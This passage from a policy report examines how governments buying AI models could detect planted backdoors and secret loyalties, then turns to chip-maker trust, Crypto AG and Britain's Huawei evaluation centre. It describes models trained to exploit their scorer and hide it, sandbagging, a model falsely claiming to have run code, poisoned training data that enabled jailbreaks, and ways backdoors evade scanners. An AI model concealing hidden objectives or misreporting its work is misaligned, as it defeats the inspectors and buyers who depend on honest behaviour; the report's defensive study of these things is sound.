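An inspector who finds the part of a model that recognises a trigger may still be unable to remove the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters whose developers had added harmless triggers. Three Latin words made the model continue an English text in French, and three others made it continue in German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but the model often still changed language when the best detectors were turned off. Other features, in the main stream of information passed between layers, did control the change. Turning those off cut the rate of switching to French by 79 percentage points in the best case. The researchers knew the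 triggers from the start, and their autoencoders did not train reliably on a 24-billion-parameter model.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025 Anthropic ran a blind auditing game that compared inspectors with different access. It trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of them found the hidden objective. Those three could examine the weights and search the training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

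This is probably the most direct evidence that a buying government should ask for more than black-box access. Still, the experiment had only four teams, and the one that failed may have been less skilled or less lucky. The successful teams had both weights and data, so it is unclear from this experiment which a government should insist on if the supplier offers only one. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a second game from 2025, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

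### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that looks for a trigger in a model's files without being told the trigger or what it does. They had noticed that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and can reproduce them. The scanner works in four steps:

1. **It gets the model to leak training text.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue. It does this 510 times, with different settings for choosing the next word. Backdoored models often write out whole planted examples, including the trigger.
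2. **It looks for recurring strings.** The scanner groups similar outputs and keeps fragments that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping fragments into longer strings, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA, and keeps the strings from the largest group.
3. **It scores candidate triggers.** The scanner cuts the strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, puts each piece in front of ordinary prompts and measures three signals. With a real trigger, the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its next words become more predictable, and its answer departs from what it would otherwise have written. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates.
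4. **It checks the model's behaviour.** The scanner adds each of the ten to further prompts and compares the answers with normal ones. It reports a backdoor if a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions much more alike, or if it more than doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 sleeper agents that gave a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code. For one of those five, the string the scanner found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Backdoors often respond to part of a trigger, so the scanner does not have to recover it exactly. In the smallest model, a single token of the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

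The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to establish that false alarms are rare. By the calculation used earlier for 10,000 clean tests, this result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 21%. The misses are a bigger problem for a buyer. In the five models with backdoors that the scanner missed, the trigger either did not appear among the recurring strings or did not reach the top ten. The final scores for these models were close to zero, so a buyer would have seen no sign of a backdoor in the results.

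Microsoft's scanner did much better than ICLScan, the black-box method whose developers reported near-perfect detection. Across four families of models, Microsoft's scanner detected 67% to 100% of the backdoored models in each family. ICLScan detected 0% to 67%, even when its prompts contained the exact behaviour it was meant to detect.

A supplier under orders would probably plant something harder to find than these backdoors. All 41 fixed-response models had learned to repeat the same phrase. Microsoft says the scanner works best on such fixed responses and should be one defence among several. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that triggers can depend on context, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger. For the last step, the tester also needs some idea of what bad behaviour looks like. The researchers had one measure for repetitive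 answers and another for insecure code, and would need a third for slanted intelligence assessments.

The scanner needs the model's files, so a ministry that uses a closed model online cannot run it without the supplier's help.

### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) looks for subjects on which a model works unusually, rather than for the trigger. The method takes a public model that is assumed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal processing but not any hidden behavior. The method then runs both models on 518 groups of ten prompts covering many subjects. If their activations differ sharply on one group,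 a human investigates that subject. This comparison doesn't require the suspect model to misbehave or even write an answer.

One of the backdoors resembles what a ministry might fear. The model favoured redistribution only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. A tester might never think of combining the two conditions. The comparison flagged them separately, with prompts about education policy and prompts from a self-described civil rights lawyer each scoring about three standard deviations above average. An inspector who saw both near the top of the list could try them together.

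The method ranked relevant subjects well above chance for all eight backdoored models in the study, but gave a weaker signal for political censorship in two Chinese models. When the researchers tried to train a model to evade detection, its backdoor went from working every time to working at most 48% of the time in the altered versions. That is encouraging, but they tried this with only one backdoor. They also placed a few of the 518 groups close to known triggers, which an inspector of an unknown model could not do. A password is harder to detect because it has no related subjects for the method to flag.

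For a closed model, the biggest difficulty is finding a clean reference model. The method worked much better when the reference came from the same family as the suspect model. For two of the backdoored models, the rankings scored about 0.75 with a reference from the same family and between 0.39 and 0.48 with one from another family. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.28. The closest relatives of a closed model are usually the same supplier's other models, which the ministry has the same reasons to distrust.

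Haselhorst and colleagues also tested the premise of Microsoft's scanner, that a backdoored model readily leaks the examples that taught it the backdoor. They used a model that quoted the villain Voldemort to users who seemed obsessed with Harry Potter, and had it generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor. They only sampled from one model and did not run the full scanner, which varies its settings and then looks for recurring strings. But the result suggests the scanner may work poorly when the trigger is a kind of request rather than a fixed phrase. The comparison with a clean model ranked the one relevant text second out of 512, so inspectors might do better with both methods than with either alone.

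### AuditBench and the case for better questions

AuditBench is the largest of these comparisons between black-box and white-box tools, and the black-box tools did best. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the hidden behaviour was right.

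The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone, and between 51.6% and 58.0% of the time with each of the three best tools, none of which needed the weights. One tool wrote the start of the model's answers, another had the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the third had it continue plain text. In each case, a second AI model wrote a large and varied set of prompts. Without the second model's help, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered the plain-text technique, the agent never used it.

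Tools that read or altered activations did worse. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit, but slightly reduced it on models trained more strongly not to confess. No tool of either kind helped much on the hardest models, where the best one beat ordinary chat by only 2.1 percentage points.

Many of AuditBench's behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation, whereas a sleeper agent's behaviour stays hidden until the trigger appears. These results therefore do not necessarily contradict Banerjee and Aarne, who call black-box tests inadequate for finding even basic backdoors. Some of the white-box tools also produced good clues that the agent failed to use. When a model had learned to cheat on programming tests, one tool found features related to the format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general coding questions.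 A human expert or a more capable agent might have followed up on that clue. The experiment did not include Microsoft's scanner or the comparison with a clean model.

AuditBench is still good evidence against assuming that inspectors will find more just because they have the weights. It suggests they should spend much of their time trying a wide variety of prompts. But the best tools used techniques that a supplier may not allow, and a ministry with only the ordinary chat service would be closer to the 35.5%.

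### Training a copy to misbehave

A model that already has a hidden behaviour should need less training to show it openly than a model that does not. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training copies of models on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while allowing only a small, randomly chosen share of the adjustable parameters to change. If the share is too small, no model learns anything, and if all the parameters can change, every model learns the behaviour. With a share between roughly 3% and 25%, models that already had the behaviour usually learned it noticeably better than models that did not.

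The researchers made five models, each with 8 billion parameters, that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers. Ten prompting techniques could not distinguish these models from clean ones, but finetuning limited to 5% of the parameters distinguished all five. The researchers then trained each backdoored model on each of the five behaviours in turn, without clean models for comparison. Four of the five models learned their own hidden behaviour best.

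The researchers also tried the method on AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B. They first checked that each model showed its hidden behaviour when prompted in the right way, and did so clearly more often than the original Qwen model. Only seven of the 13 passed. The method distinguished all seven from the original, even though the training examples were related to the hidden behaviour but did not match it exactly. The model that favoured Russia failed the check, so there is no result for the model closest to what a government buyer would fear.

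The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had deliberately planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, sometimes falsely claims to have run code. With only 5% of its parameters free to change, its level of false claims reached 64% of the level with all parameters free. On the same measure, it scored zero for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which it was known to do.

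With this method, testers might not have to try the endless conditions that could activate a secret loyalty. A ministry would need only examples of the behaviour, such as answers slanted towards the supplier's home government. But the training does not reveal what activates the behaviour, and Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method misses a secret loyalty or raises a false alarm. They also say that suppliers could adapt their existing finetuning services to offer such tests without showing anyone the weights.

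### Reading the training data

Lamerton and Roger found that inspecting the training data worked better than questioning the finished model. They mixed conversations that taught a secret loyalty into ordinary ones, in three proportions. From each mixture, they gave 100 randomly chosen conversations to another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and asked it to rate how worrying each one was from one to five.

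| Planted share of the data | Planted conversations expected in a sample of 100 | Conversations rated five | Planted conversations among those rated five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | About 12 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | About 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | About 3 | 3 | 1 |

Even in the mixture with the smallest share of planted conversations, an inspector who read the three top-rated conversations would have found a planted one. Questioning had almost never exposed the models trained on these mixtures. But the counts are tiny, and the planted conversations encouraged extreme acts such as political violence, which is easy to recognise. Examples that taught a model to play down one country's military strength would look much more like ordinary text.

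Searching all of a large model's training data would be far harder. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. In their example of a leading model trained on 100 trillion tokens, 250 documents averaging 1,150 tokens each would make up about three billionths of the data. If every document were that length, the data would contain about 87 billion documents, and a random sample of a million would have only a 0.3% chance of including a planted one.

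Inspectors could have software read every document, but if it wrongly flagged one innocent document in a thousand, they would have 87 million false alarms to sort through. Inspectors who know what kind of behaviour to look for can search for text likely to teach it, but planted text can look entirely innocent. Banerjee and Aarne point to experiments in which poisoned data escaped detection even when the defenders knew exactly what the attack was meant to achieve. They know of no technique that detects several attacks of this type.

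After a model's main training, developers usually train it further on a much smaller dataset, and inspectors could use software to check all of that dataset. Lamerton and Roger created their main loyal models at this stage, with about 60,000 conversations. A supplier that planted a loyalty in the same way would have much less data to hide the examples in. But inspectors would also need proof that the data they checked was the data used to produce the weights.

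Finding poisoned text in the training data would not by itself prove that the supplier put it there. In 2025 a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and the text let users get around the model's safeguards. Inspectors who found something similar would have to work out whether the supplier had planted it or had failed to notice it. Training records and interviews with staff would help more with that than another scan of the weights.

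### A mathematical limit on detection

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under certain assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no practical test will find.

Their first result, for black-box access, proves that any model can be backdoored so that a tester who can query both the original and the backdoored version has no practical way to find even one input on which they differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. Most experts accept this assumption, and the security of signed software updates also depends on it.

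The second result is stronger but covers fewer models. For certain simple types of neural network, even an inspector with all the weights and training data cannot efficiently tell a backdoored model from a clean one. The proof assumes that no computer can solve certain mathematical problems in a reasonable time. One of these is related to the problems behind some modern encryption, and another involves finding a faint pattern in noisy data.

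The second proof does not cover large language models trained in the usual way, and a supplier acting under orders might well plant a much cruder backdoor. Scanners are therefore still useful, because they can catch careless attackers and make a careful attacker's job harder. But a government should not expect a scanner to certify that a model is clean, especially if it fears an intelligence agency that employs good cryptographers. The proofs also apply only to tests of the model and its data, so an engineer who helped plant a backdoor that such tests cannot detect could still tell an inspector about it.

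### Using these methods at a supplier's site

Inspectors could in principle use all these methods on the supplier's computers and take away only the results. The methods differ in what they require from the supplier, and inspectors would also have to bring some knowledge or material of their own.

| Method | What the supplier must provide | What the inspectors must bring | Largest model tested, in parameters |
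|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights, on a machine where inspectors can run the model | A way to measure the bad behaviour | 14 billion |
| Comparison with a clean model | The model's activations on thousands of prompts | A similar model they believe is clean | 9 billion |
| Limited-parameter finetuning | A copy they can train | Examples of the suspected behaviour | 35 billion |
| AuditBench's best tools | Prompting without the usual chat format | A second model to write varied prompts | 70 billion |
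| Monitoring of training data | The data | A model to rate the examples | 7 billion |

Suppliers would reasonably object to some of this. The scanner makes a model write out its training data, which the supplier may regard as a trade secret. The comparison method produces a second model that imitates the supplier's model on ordinary prompts, so the supplier would probably not want it taken off its premises. Limited-parameter finetuning produces copies that misbehave openly. To address these objections, the supplier could keep all such material on its own machines and delete it afterwards, but the inspectors would then have to trust those machines, or help choose and check them.

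None of these studies tested a leading closed model. Banerjee and Aarne cite public estimates that one such model, GPT-4.5, has around 5 trillion parameters, about 70 times as many as the largest model in the table. The scanner might handle a model of that size fairly well, since it only has to run the model. The comparison method requires training a second model, which takes more computation as the suspect model gets larger. Haselhorst and colleagues say they have no evidence about how well their method would work at larger scales.

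The published detection rates are probably also too optimistic, because in most of these experiments researchers added the hidden behaviour to a finished model with a short period of extra training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, which may make the behaviour easier to find. A supplier could instead spread its planted examples throughout training.

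Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government organise exercises in which security companies try to poison leading models. If a supplier let inspectors search for the resulting backdoors without telling them what to look for, a buying government would learn much more about how well detection methods work than it can from high scores on small models.

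## Whether the hardware's maker can be trusted

A ministry can use an enclave without trusting the model's supplier, but it has to trust the chip's maker, because only the maker can vouch for the signature on an attestation report. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, the main makers of enclave hardware for large models, are all American. A foreign ministry that runs an American model in an American enclave therefore depends just as much on the US government, even though it depends less on the model's supplier.

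Advocates of confidential computing still think a ministry gains by relying on the chip maker. The maker sells the same product to banks, rival governments and the US government. It often doesn't know which chips will end up in a ministry, and it would lose a lot of business if anyone found a backdoor. Sceptics reply that the ministry now has to trust the part of the system it is least able to inspect.

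### Five things to trust

| What the ministry trusts | Can it inspect this? | Can it replace this? |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's design | No. Makers keep the circuits of their AI chips secret | Only by buying another maker's chip |
| Its manufacture | Only by destroying sample chips and comparing them with a design it does not have | Hardly. Very few factories can make such chips, and the most important are in Taiwan |
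| Its firmware, the software built into the chip | In part. Intel and AMD have published source code for some of theirs | No. The chip accepts only security firmware that the maker has signed |
| The signing keys | No. They are useless unless they stay secret | No. The maker installs and certifies them |
| The maker's verification service | No, though it can compare the service's answers with its own | Largely. It can run its own verifier, but still needs the maker's certificates and expected hashes |

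The signing keys probably deserve the most attention, because a home government could misuse them without altering any chips. If the maker certified a key that was not inside a chip, every check would succeed and the ministry would encrypt its documents for an unprotected machine. Someone who stole a genuine key could deceive the ministry in the same way.

Running its own verifier protects the ministry from a false answer by the maker's service, but not from a false certificate. The maker can also withdraw certificates, which it needs to do when a key leaks. If it withdrew the certificates for the ministry's chips under orders, the supplier's key server would not release the model's weights to them, and the ministry would lose the model even though nobody had touched the hardware.

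Outside laboratories check some of this. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* announces that the H100 passed at Level 2 of FIPS 140-3, a government standard for equipment that encrypts data. Level 2, the second of four levels, requires that physical tampering leave visible signs, but it doesn't require active defences against tampering. The validation covers only the chip's cryptographic functions. The American and Canadian governments run the scheme, so it offers little reassurance to a ministry that distrusts the American government.

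### Crypto AG

Governments have unknowingly bought security equipment from an adversary before. Crypto AG was a Swiss company that made cipher machines, which encrypt messages. From the 1950s, its founder, Boris Hagelin, had an understanding with American intelligence about which countries could buy his better models. On 12 June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly became equal owners of the company, according to Crypto Museum, a Dutch website on the history of cipher machines. The two agencies rigged the machines so that they could easily break the codes.

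Daily Sabah (2020) reports that Crypto supplied about 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and several in South America. American allies were also targets, and SPYSCAPE lists Italy, Spain and Turkey among them. In the 1980s Crypto's machines accounted for about 40% of the foreign communications that American codebreakers processed, according to a classified CIA history whose writers may have wanted to make the operation look good. SPYSCAPE, citing Crypto Museum, reports that the agencies decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages in 1988, or 80% to 90% of Iran's traffic.

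Some of Crypto's engineers noticed weaknesses, but their managers deflected their concerns. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, on espionage charges and held him for nine months. According to *Coffee or Die*, a military affairs magazine, he had not known about the operation, but after his release he claimed that the machines were rigged, and the company dismissed him. Several countries suspended or cancelled their contracts, but Iran soon resumed buying. The BND sold its shares to the CIA on 30 June 1994. In 1995 the *Baltimore Sun* reported that American intelligence had rigged the machines, but the CIA kept the company until February 2018.

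Proof came in February 2020, when the *Washington Post*, the German broadcaster ZDF and Swiss television published an account based on the leaked CIA history. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) quotes the CIA calling the operation the "intelligence coup of the century". The CIA had sold the company two years before the account was published, after the agencies had owned it for nearly 48 years.

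The Crypto case counts against two common reassurances, that the customer owns the hardware and that its maker is based in a neutral country. Customers owned the machines and kept them in their own buildings, but most lacked the skill to find what was wrong with them. Buyers trusted Crypto partly because Switzerland was neutral, but a Swiss parliamentary inquiry later found that Swiss intelligence had known about the foreign ownership since 1993. The Soviet Union and China suspected the company's Western ties and never bought from it.

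The Crypto AG case does not show that NVIDIA or Intel is similarly compromised. Crypto was a small company that two intelligence agencies owned outright. NVIDIA is a huge listed company where more people would presumably have to keep a secret, and independent researchers constantly take its products apart. But neither Crypto's commercial interest in its reputation nor nearly three decades of suspicion after Bühler's arrest protected its customers.

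### China's complaint about the H20

China accused the American chip maker NVIDIA of something similar in 2025. NVIDIA had designed its H20 chip to comply with US limits on exports to China. The US government blocked sales of the chip in April and let them resume in July. About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator demanded an explanation of the H20's "backdoor safety risks" and supporting materials.

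According to a translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator gave two grounds for concern: US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Neither shows that an H20 contained a backdoor. China also had a commercial motive for raising doubts about American chips, because it wants its companies to use Chinese ones.

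NVIDIA told the Associated Press that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that building in such controls would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cites the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but gave the government a way to read them, and researchers found serious flaws in it. NVIDIA's engineering argument is good, but the Clipper Chip also shows that the American government has asked for exactly what NVIDIA's foreign customers fear. NVIDIA's denial gives those customers no way to check whether its chips have backdoors.

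### The American bills on chip tracking

The lawmakers whom China cited wanted to stop chip smuggling. In May 2025 Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported high-end chips to have security mechanisms that detect smuggling. An August 2025 version (House Rules Committee, 2025) would have required chips to have a means of verifying their location before they could be exported. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, as Huizenga announced in *UNANIMOUS*.

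A longer text from June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give the Commerce Department more ways to check. The department could use on-site audits, regular statements from an American company that controls the chips, or a signal between each chip and a trusted server. It could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user. The amendment would not direct the department to require a kill switch or geofencing, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. But within two years the department would have to study stronger measures, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use", and consider whether they might create new vulnerabilities.

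NVIDIA has built its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers prove which chips they have and where they are. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* that it had no kill switch when it launched in December 2025. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs would have to use it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that its records feed audits by the Commerce Department. In its earlier denial, NVIDIA had contrasted hardware backdoors with optional software that the user controls, but Fleet Intelligence is no longer optional for these companies.

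The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA did not confirm this. Foster also plans a stricter bill, under which an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate and could not connect until the licence was verified. That would be much closer to an off switch, because the licensing authority could refuse to renew the licence.

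On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the annual defence bill. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), he was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Congress had not yet voted on the package. NVIDIA has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips. None of these accounts contains evidence of a backdoor in the H20.

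NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before Scott's committee the same day. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told senators that "the U.S. government sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully". He was talking about exports rather than backdoors, and any chief executive would promise to obey the law. But a foreign ministry should believe him and consider what U.S. law might later require NVIDIA to do.

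The US government could use a record of each chip's current user to learn which hardware a ministry depends on, though location tracking would not let it read prompts. The record would also weaken the argument that a chip maker cannot target a ministry because it doesn't know where its chips end up. An isolated site could not answer an outside signal, so the department would probably rely on audits or an American company's statements instead. Either could bring outsiders back into a building the ministry had closed to them.

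### Who holds the building

Enclaves protect better against software attacks than against physical ones. In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the enclave protections of recent Intel and AMD processors. Both companies replied that they had not designed these protections to withstand such attacks, which leaves physical security to whoever runs the data centre.

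That position is reasonable for most customers, who worry about hackers and dishonest administrators and trust a large cloud company's guards. It is less helpful to a ministry, because the party the ministry fears may own the building or be able to give orders to its owner.

If the supplier runs the enclave in its own data centre, the safety of the ministry's documents depends on the supplier not tampering with the machines. It is safer for an independent cloud company to run the enclave, provided the supplier's home government has no power over that company. A ministry that used a system like Anthropic's, which relies on cloud providers for physical security, would want to know which country the servers were in, who could enter the room, and whether anyone recorded their visits.

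When the ministry hosts the machines, the risk shifts to the supplier, because the ministry's staff could use their physical access to steal the weights even if the chip's certificate is valid.

An ordinary attestation report doesn't show where a machine is. A ministry could confirm that a genuine chip is running the right software without knowing whether the machine is in a guarded hall or an adversary's laboratory. The location tracking that China objected to could therefore also help a customer, if the customer received the results and could verify them.

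### Open designs, several makers and guarded premises

One response is to publish the design of the parts that hold the keys and measure the software. Google and the British non-profit lowRISC launched OpenTitan with other partners in 2019, and the project has produced an openly designed security chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started a similar project, Caliptra, in 2022 for a security block that makers can build into larger chips. A ministry's engineers can read these designs and look for extra functions, which they cannot do with an ordinary commercial chip.

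Even with an open security chip, the ministry must still trust the processor and the GPU, which handle its documents in readable form. A published design also doesn't prove that the factory followed it. In 2023 researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Germany tested how well outsiders could check this. They photographed four types of chip under an electron microscope and compared the pictures with design files in which colleagues had made 40 small changes. They found 37 of the changes, and the three they missed were all in the most modern chip, a 28-nanometre one. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips are several generations beyond that, with 208 billion transistors, and NVIDIA does not publish their design. This kind of check therefore seems practical for a small open security chip but not for a whole GPU.

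Buying hardware from several countries would make it harder for one government to control everything. It would make the hardware's signed reports harder to forge, but it would not make the ministry's document safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system needs signed reports from both a processor and a GPU, and that each maker independently has a 2% chance of being compromised. Forging both reports requires both makers, and the chance that both are compromised is 0.04%. But either chip could leak the document, because both see it, and the chance that at least one maker is compromised is about 4%.

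Combining hardware from different countries protects documents better when the added hardware never handles them in readable form. A network device from another country can block a GPU's outgoing traffic without decrypting anything, and the low-trust designs for AI agreements use simple cable devices for a related purpose. Running the model itself on another country's chips is harder. The leading closed models run mainly on American hardware, and a supplier would have to adapt its software and entrust its weights to foreign chips. An American supplier is unlikely to do that with Chinese chips.

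Guarded premises address more of the problem than the other two responses, at least for secrecy. If the machines are in the ministry's own building with no outside connection, a chip with a hidden remote control cannot receive commands from outside, and a false certificate does not give an outsider the documents. The ministry still needs the chips to calculate correctly, since a rigged chip could in principle alter answers, but it no longer needs the maker's signature to keep its documents secret. The supplier does need that signature to be sure that its weights are inside a real enclave, but an American supplier has less reason than a foreign ministry to distrust an American chip maker.

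The supplier's remaining fear is that the ministry's staff will physically attack the machines. The two sides could post guards together, seal the server cabinets and agree on who may open them, much as arms inspectors and their hosts do. A neutral site might also work, but the ministry would want its own staff there, because Crypto AG's customers thought they were buying from a neutral country.

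## Whether the inspected model is the one in use

Even an honest and thorough inspection covers only the version the inspectors saw. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Raphaël Millet of the security company Mithril warn in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (2024) that a malicious supplier could then deploy a different model without users being able to tell.

British inspectors faced the same problem with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. They spent years trying to show that the software they had read was the software running in British networks.

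### The Huawei centre

Huawei became prominent in Britain in 2004, when it won work on a major upgrade of BT's network. It later won contracts with Vodafone, EE, O2 and others. In 2010 the company agreed with the British government to set up a centre to look for weaknesses in the equipment it sold in Britain. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, that November. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015*, Huawei owned the centre, employed its staff and paid for all of it.

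The government controlled who the inspectors were and what they worked on, to offset the risk of having the supplier pay them. Permanent staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The centre's managing director in 2015 had spent 40 years at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. GCHQ's cyber security arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), decided which products mattered to national security and approved each year's work programme.

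In 2014 the government added an Oversight Board, after a parliamentary committee asked for stronger GCHQ involvement. A senior GCHQ official chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members included civil servants and executives from BT and Vodafone. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say. Every year the accountants Ernst & Young checked, at the government's expense, whether the centre was operating independently of Huawei's headquarters. They found no major problems in the years covered by the 2015, 2020 and 2021 reports, but they did find small ones. For example, three reports on low-impact flaws had reached Huawei before their formal release to the NCSC or the network operators.

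The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) had only 38 staff at the end of 2018 and completed 39 product evaluations that year, according to its Oversight Board. It also moved that year into a building that British security teams had assessed as secure and that Huawei had approved for holding all its source code. A ministry and an AI supplier could copy this arrangement for model weights, though the supplier would be taking a greater risk, since anyone who stole the weights could run them immediately.

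### Matching the code to the equipment

The centre's staff read Huawei's source code, so they also had to show that this code produced the binaries, or compiled files, running in British networks. They planned to compile the code themselves and compare the result with Huawei's version, a check they called binary equivalence. The two files could differ as long as somebody could explain every difference.

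The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed, because Huawei's staff in China had sent only the code for the features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and appears to have supplied it from 2017. By 2018 the centre had matched one product, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software that the operators did not have.

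The main obstacle was the way Huawei built its software. Its build machines still held files from earlier jobs, and some of its compilers could produce different output from the same input. In the software for one mobile base station, the centre found 70 complete copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. In 2018 the board said it could offer "only limited assurance". The reason it gave, as quoted by DatacenterDynamics, was that nobody could trace the software in use back to the source code the centre had examined.

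By the end of 2019, eight years after the first attempt, the centre had verified eight builds. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* calls this a bespoke project, because Huawei's ordinary build process still did not produce matching files, and the NCSC doubted that the project would last. The centre also had to examine five versions of the same 5G base station, which four British operators were using. Huawei said that all five came from a global product line but gave the centre no evidence, so the British inspectors could not rely on work done in other countries.

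### What "limited assurance" meant

In 2015 the board was satisfied that the centre's work reduced the risks to national security enough. From 2018 it repeatedly offered only limited assurance, because of bad engineering rather than any discovery of spying. The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018, and the NCSC said it did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

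The NCSC argued that finding so many faults showed that the inspection system was working. That seems fair, since Britain knew far more about Huawei's equipment than a buyer who had only the company's word. But a deliberate weakness can look just like a careless mistake, and it is easier to hide in a product full of such mistakes. The inspectors could report a flaw and insist on a repair without learning why it was there.

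### Why Britain removed Huawei anyway

The United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in May 2019 and tightened the sanctions a year later. Because the centre belonged to Huawei, the new rules could have stopped the company from sending it equipment, designs and binaries. The NCSC concluded that its strategy for managing the risk could not work while this legal problem lasted. Huawei solved the problem in November 2020 by moving the centre into a separate company.

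The sanctions also forced Huawei to redesign its products without American technology. The NCSC expected the company to use new and untested tools under great time pressure. The centre would have had to examine the tools as well as the products, with a staff it could not easily expand. The NCSC thought gaining confidence in the new equipment would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

In July 2020 the UK government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after December 2020 and ordered them to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027 (*Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*). In October 2022 it made the removal legally binding on 35 operators (*Huawei legal notices issued*, 2022). The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) continued its work because older equipment was still in use. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual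 Report 2021* records good progress on particular faults but no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's products.

The decisive reason in 2020 was that a third country's sanctions were about to change the product faster than the inspectors could follow. A ministry that inspects an AI model could face the same problem without sanctions, because suppliers replace models so often.

### Microsoft's and Kaspersky's centres

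Other companies let governments read source code on a smaller scale. Microsoft has run a programme for governments since 2003 and later opened "transparency centers" in several regions. Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, opened its first such center in Zurich in 2018. Visitors there could read its code and updates, and rebuild the software to compare it with the version on sale.

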